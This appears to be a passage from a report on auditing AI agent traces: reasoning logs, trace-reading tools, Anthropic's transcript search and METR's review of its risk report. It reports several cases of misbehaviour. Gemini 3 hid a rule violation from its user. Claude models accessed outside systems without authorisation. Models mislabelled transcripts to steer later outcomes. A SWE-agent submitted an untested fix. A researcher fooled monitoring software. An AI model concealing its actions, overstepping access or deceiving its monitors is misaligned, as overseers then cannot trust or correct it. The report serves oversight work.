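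Bogdan and colleagues also intervened inside the model, on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. The results agreed in direction with resampling for 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They consider this substantial because blocking attention mainly captures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Even so, an investigator shouldn't treat the two methods as interchangeable.

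This type of access requires the model's weights, which a company using a hosted model doesn't have. Resampling requires less, but it still needs the exact reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini interface returns only the final output by default, and developers can ask for summaries of the reasoning. An engineer can't resample from a summary because it isn't the text the model continued from.

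### Whether to keep the reasoning

Developers of tracing tools disagree about whether written reasoning belongs in an audit record. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder leaves it out because the same model can reason differently about the same email on each attempt, and because the text may repeat anything the customer wrote, including private details. Readers may also mistake the reasoning for an explanation of the agent's decision. For example, a supervisor who finds "the parcel arrived damaged" in an official log may accept it as the reason and close the case.

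The counterargument is that reasoning can reveal things that appear nowhere else. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official tutorial by Google and its data-science site Kaggle. When a tool returned an unexpected response, Gemini 3, since replaced by newer models, identified in its reasoning both the rule that applied and a safe way to refuse. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user. The final answer alone would have concealed the problem. But a reader argued in a comment that one version of the test had ambiguous instructions. They told the agent to have a tool generate code for a calculation, which is different from running the code, so some of the supposed violations may have been correct behaviour. The reasoning was therefore good evidence that the agent concealed what it did, but it didn't reliably show what the rule required.

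The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which a person took the model's place. A researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR infers that current models would find evading them very hard. That inference depends on models writing down what they plan. The researcher had little reason to keep anything out of the notes, because they weren't monitored, but Google's accident shows that training can teach a model to leave things out.

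The case for keeping the reasoning seems stronger. The text the model wrote was part of the input to the refund request, though the model might write something else next time. The hint experiment shows that such text can influence an outcome even when it misstates the reasons. The privacy objection is a reason to encrypt the text and limit who can read it. A company should also store the text apart from the inputs and permissions and mark it as the model's own output, so that no rule checker accepts "a manager approved this" as an approval.

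### Reading thousands of traces

A supervisor can read the reasoning behind one refund in a few minutes. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing the behaviour of AI systems, calls human reading of larger collections slow, subjective and hard to scale, although such reading can produce useful descriptions such as "this agent is cautious under uncertainty". Several tools therefore have a model do the first reading. In Transluce's Docent, for example, people ask a question in ordinary language about many traces, and a model finds the relevant passages.

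#### A vocabulary for what agents do

Readers can compare traces only if they use the same words for the same behaviour. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared vocabulary from 565 descriptions of agents in 20 research papers. The vocabulary has ten main actions, such as planning, retrieval and reflection, divided into 46 narrower actions and 120 specific behaviours. The paper's software splits a trace into turns, has a model pick out passages in the agent's reasoning and actions, and labels each passage. It then counts the labels and summarises the run, linking each label to the words that support it.

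To test the vocabulary, two people independently labelled 20 new sentences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Who labelled the sentences | Agreement on the ten main actions | Agreement on the narrower actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| A model and one of the people | 0.74 | 0.71 |

These are good scores, but the sentences were researchers' descriptions of agents, which are probably easier to classify than passages from a messy trace.

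The tool's most interesting finding came from a failed attempt by SWE-agent to fix a bug. The agent noted that it should test its change but couldn't run the necessary server, then submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 runs and found it in four of 16 failures and one of 16 successes. A gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the pattern is a reason to read a run more closely but not yet a sign that it failed. The difference was clearer for passages in which the agent reflected on its own work, which made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones (95% interval for the difference: 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points).

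Gao and colleagues say that their checks support broad comparisons between agents, but that using the specific labels for diagnosis needs more validation. The labels also can't cover anything the trace leaves out. For example, SWE-agent's own records omitted rejected tool calls in many of the runs that Dai and colleagues examined.

#### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

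Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which came to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, a task that would take a person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

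Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but they all came from security tests built by the same outside partner. Such a small and similar sample is weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents. The second stage also couldn't recover anything the first hadn't flagged. A company searching its own traces could add some with several kinds of known faults and count how many the search misses.

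The commands a model ran in such an incident may not be enough to show what it was doing. A model that believed it was in a simulation could run the same commands as one that had noticed it was on the real internet and carried on. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish the two cases, though it may not faithfully reflect why the model acted.

Models that read traces can also be unreliable for reasons other than lack of skill. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. The simulations don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work, but they are a good reason for people to check a random sample of the traces that a model has labelled harmless.

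### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

Outside reviewers often see a company's account of its traces rather than the traces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour widely. Part of the argument rests on tests of the models' behaviour, and an appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

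METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

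Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Traces may look equally clean whether a model couldn't do much harm or wouldn't try, so a low estimate based on limited capabilities needs to be reassessed whenever a more capable model arrives.

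The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For an earlier review in March, METR (2026) had also received non-public evidence from Anthropic and could draw on its own measurements of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. In October the reviewers could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but without the underlying transcripts they couldn't look for incidents that the company's monitors had missed. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, since METR agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.
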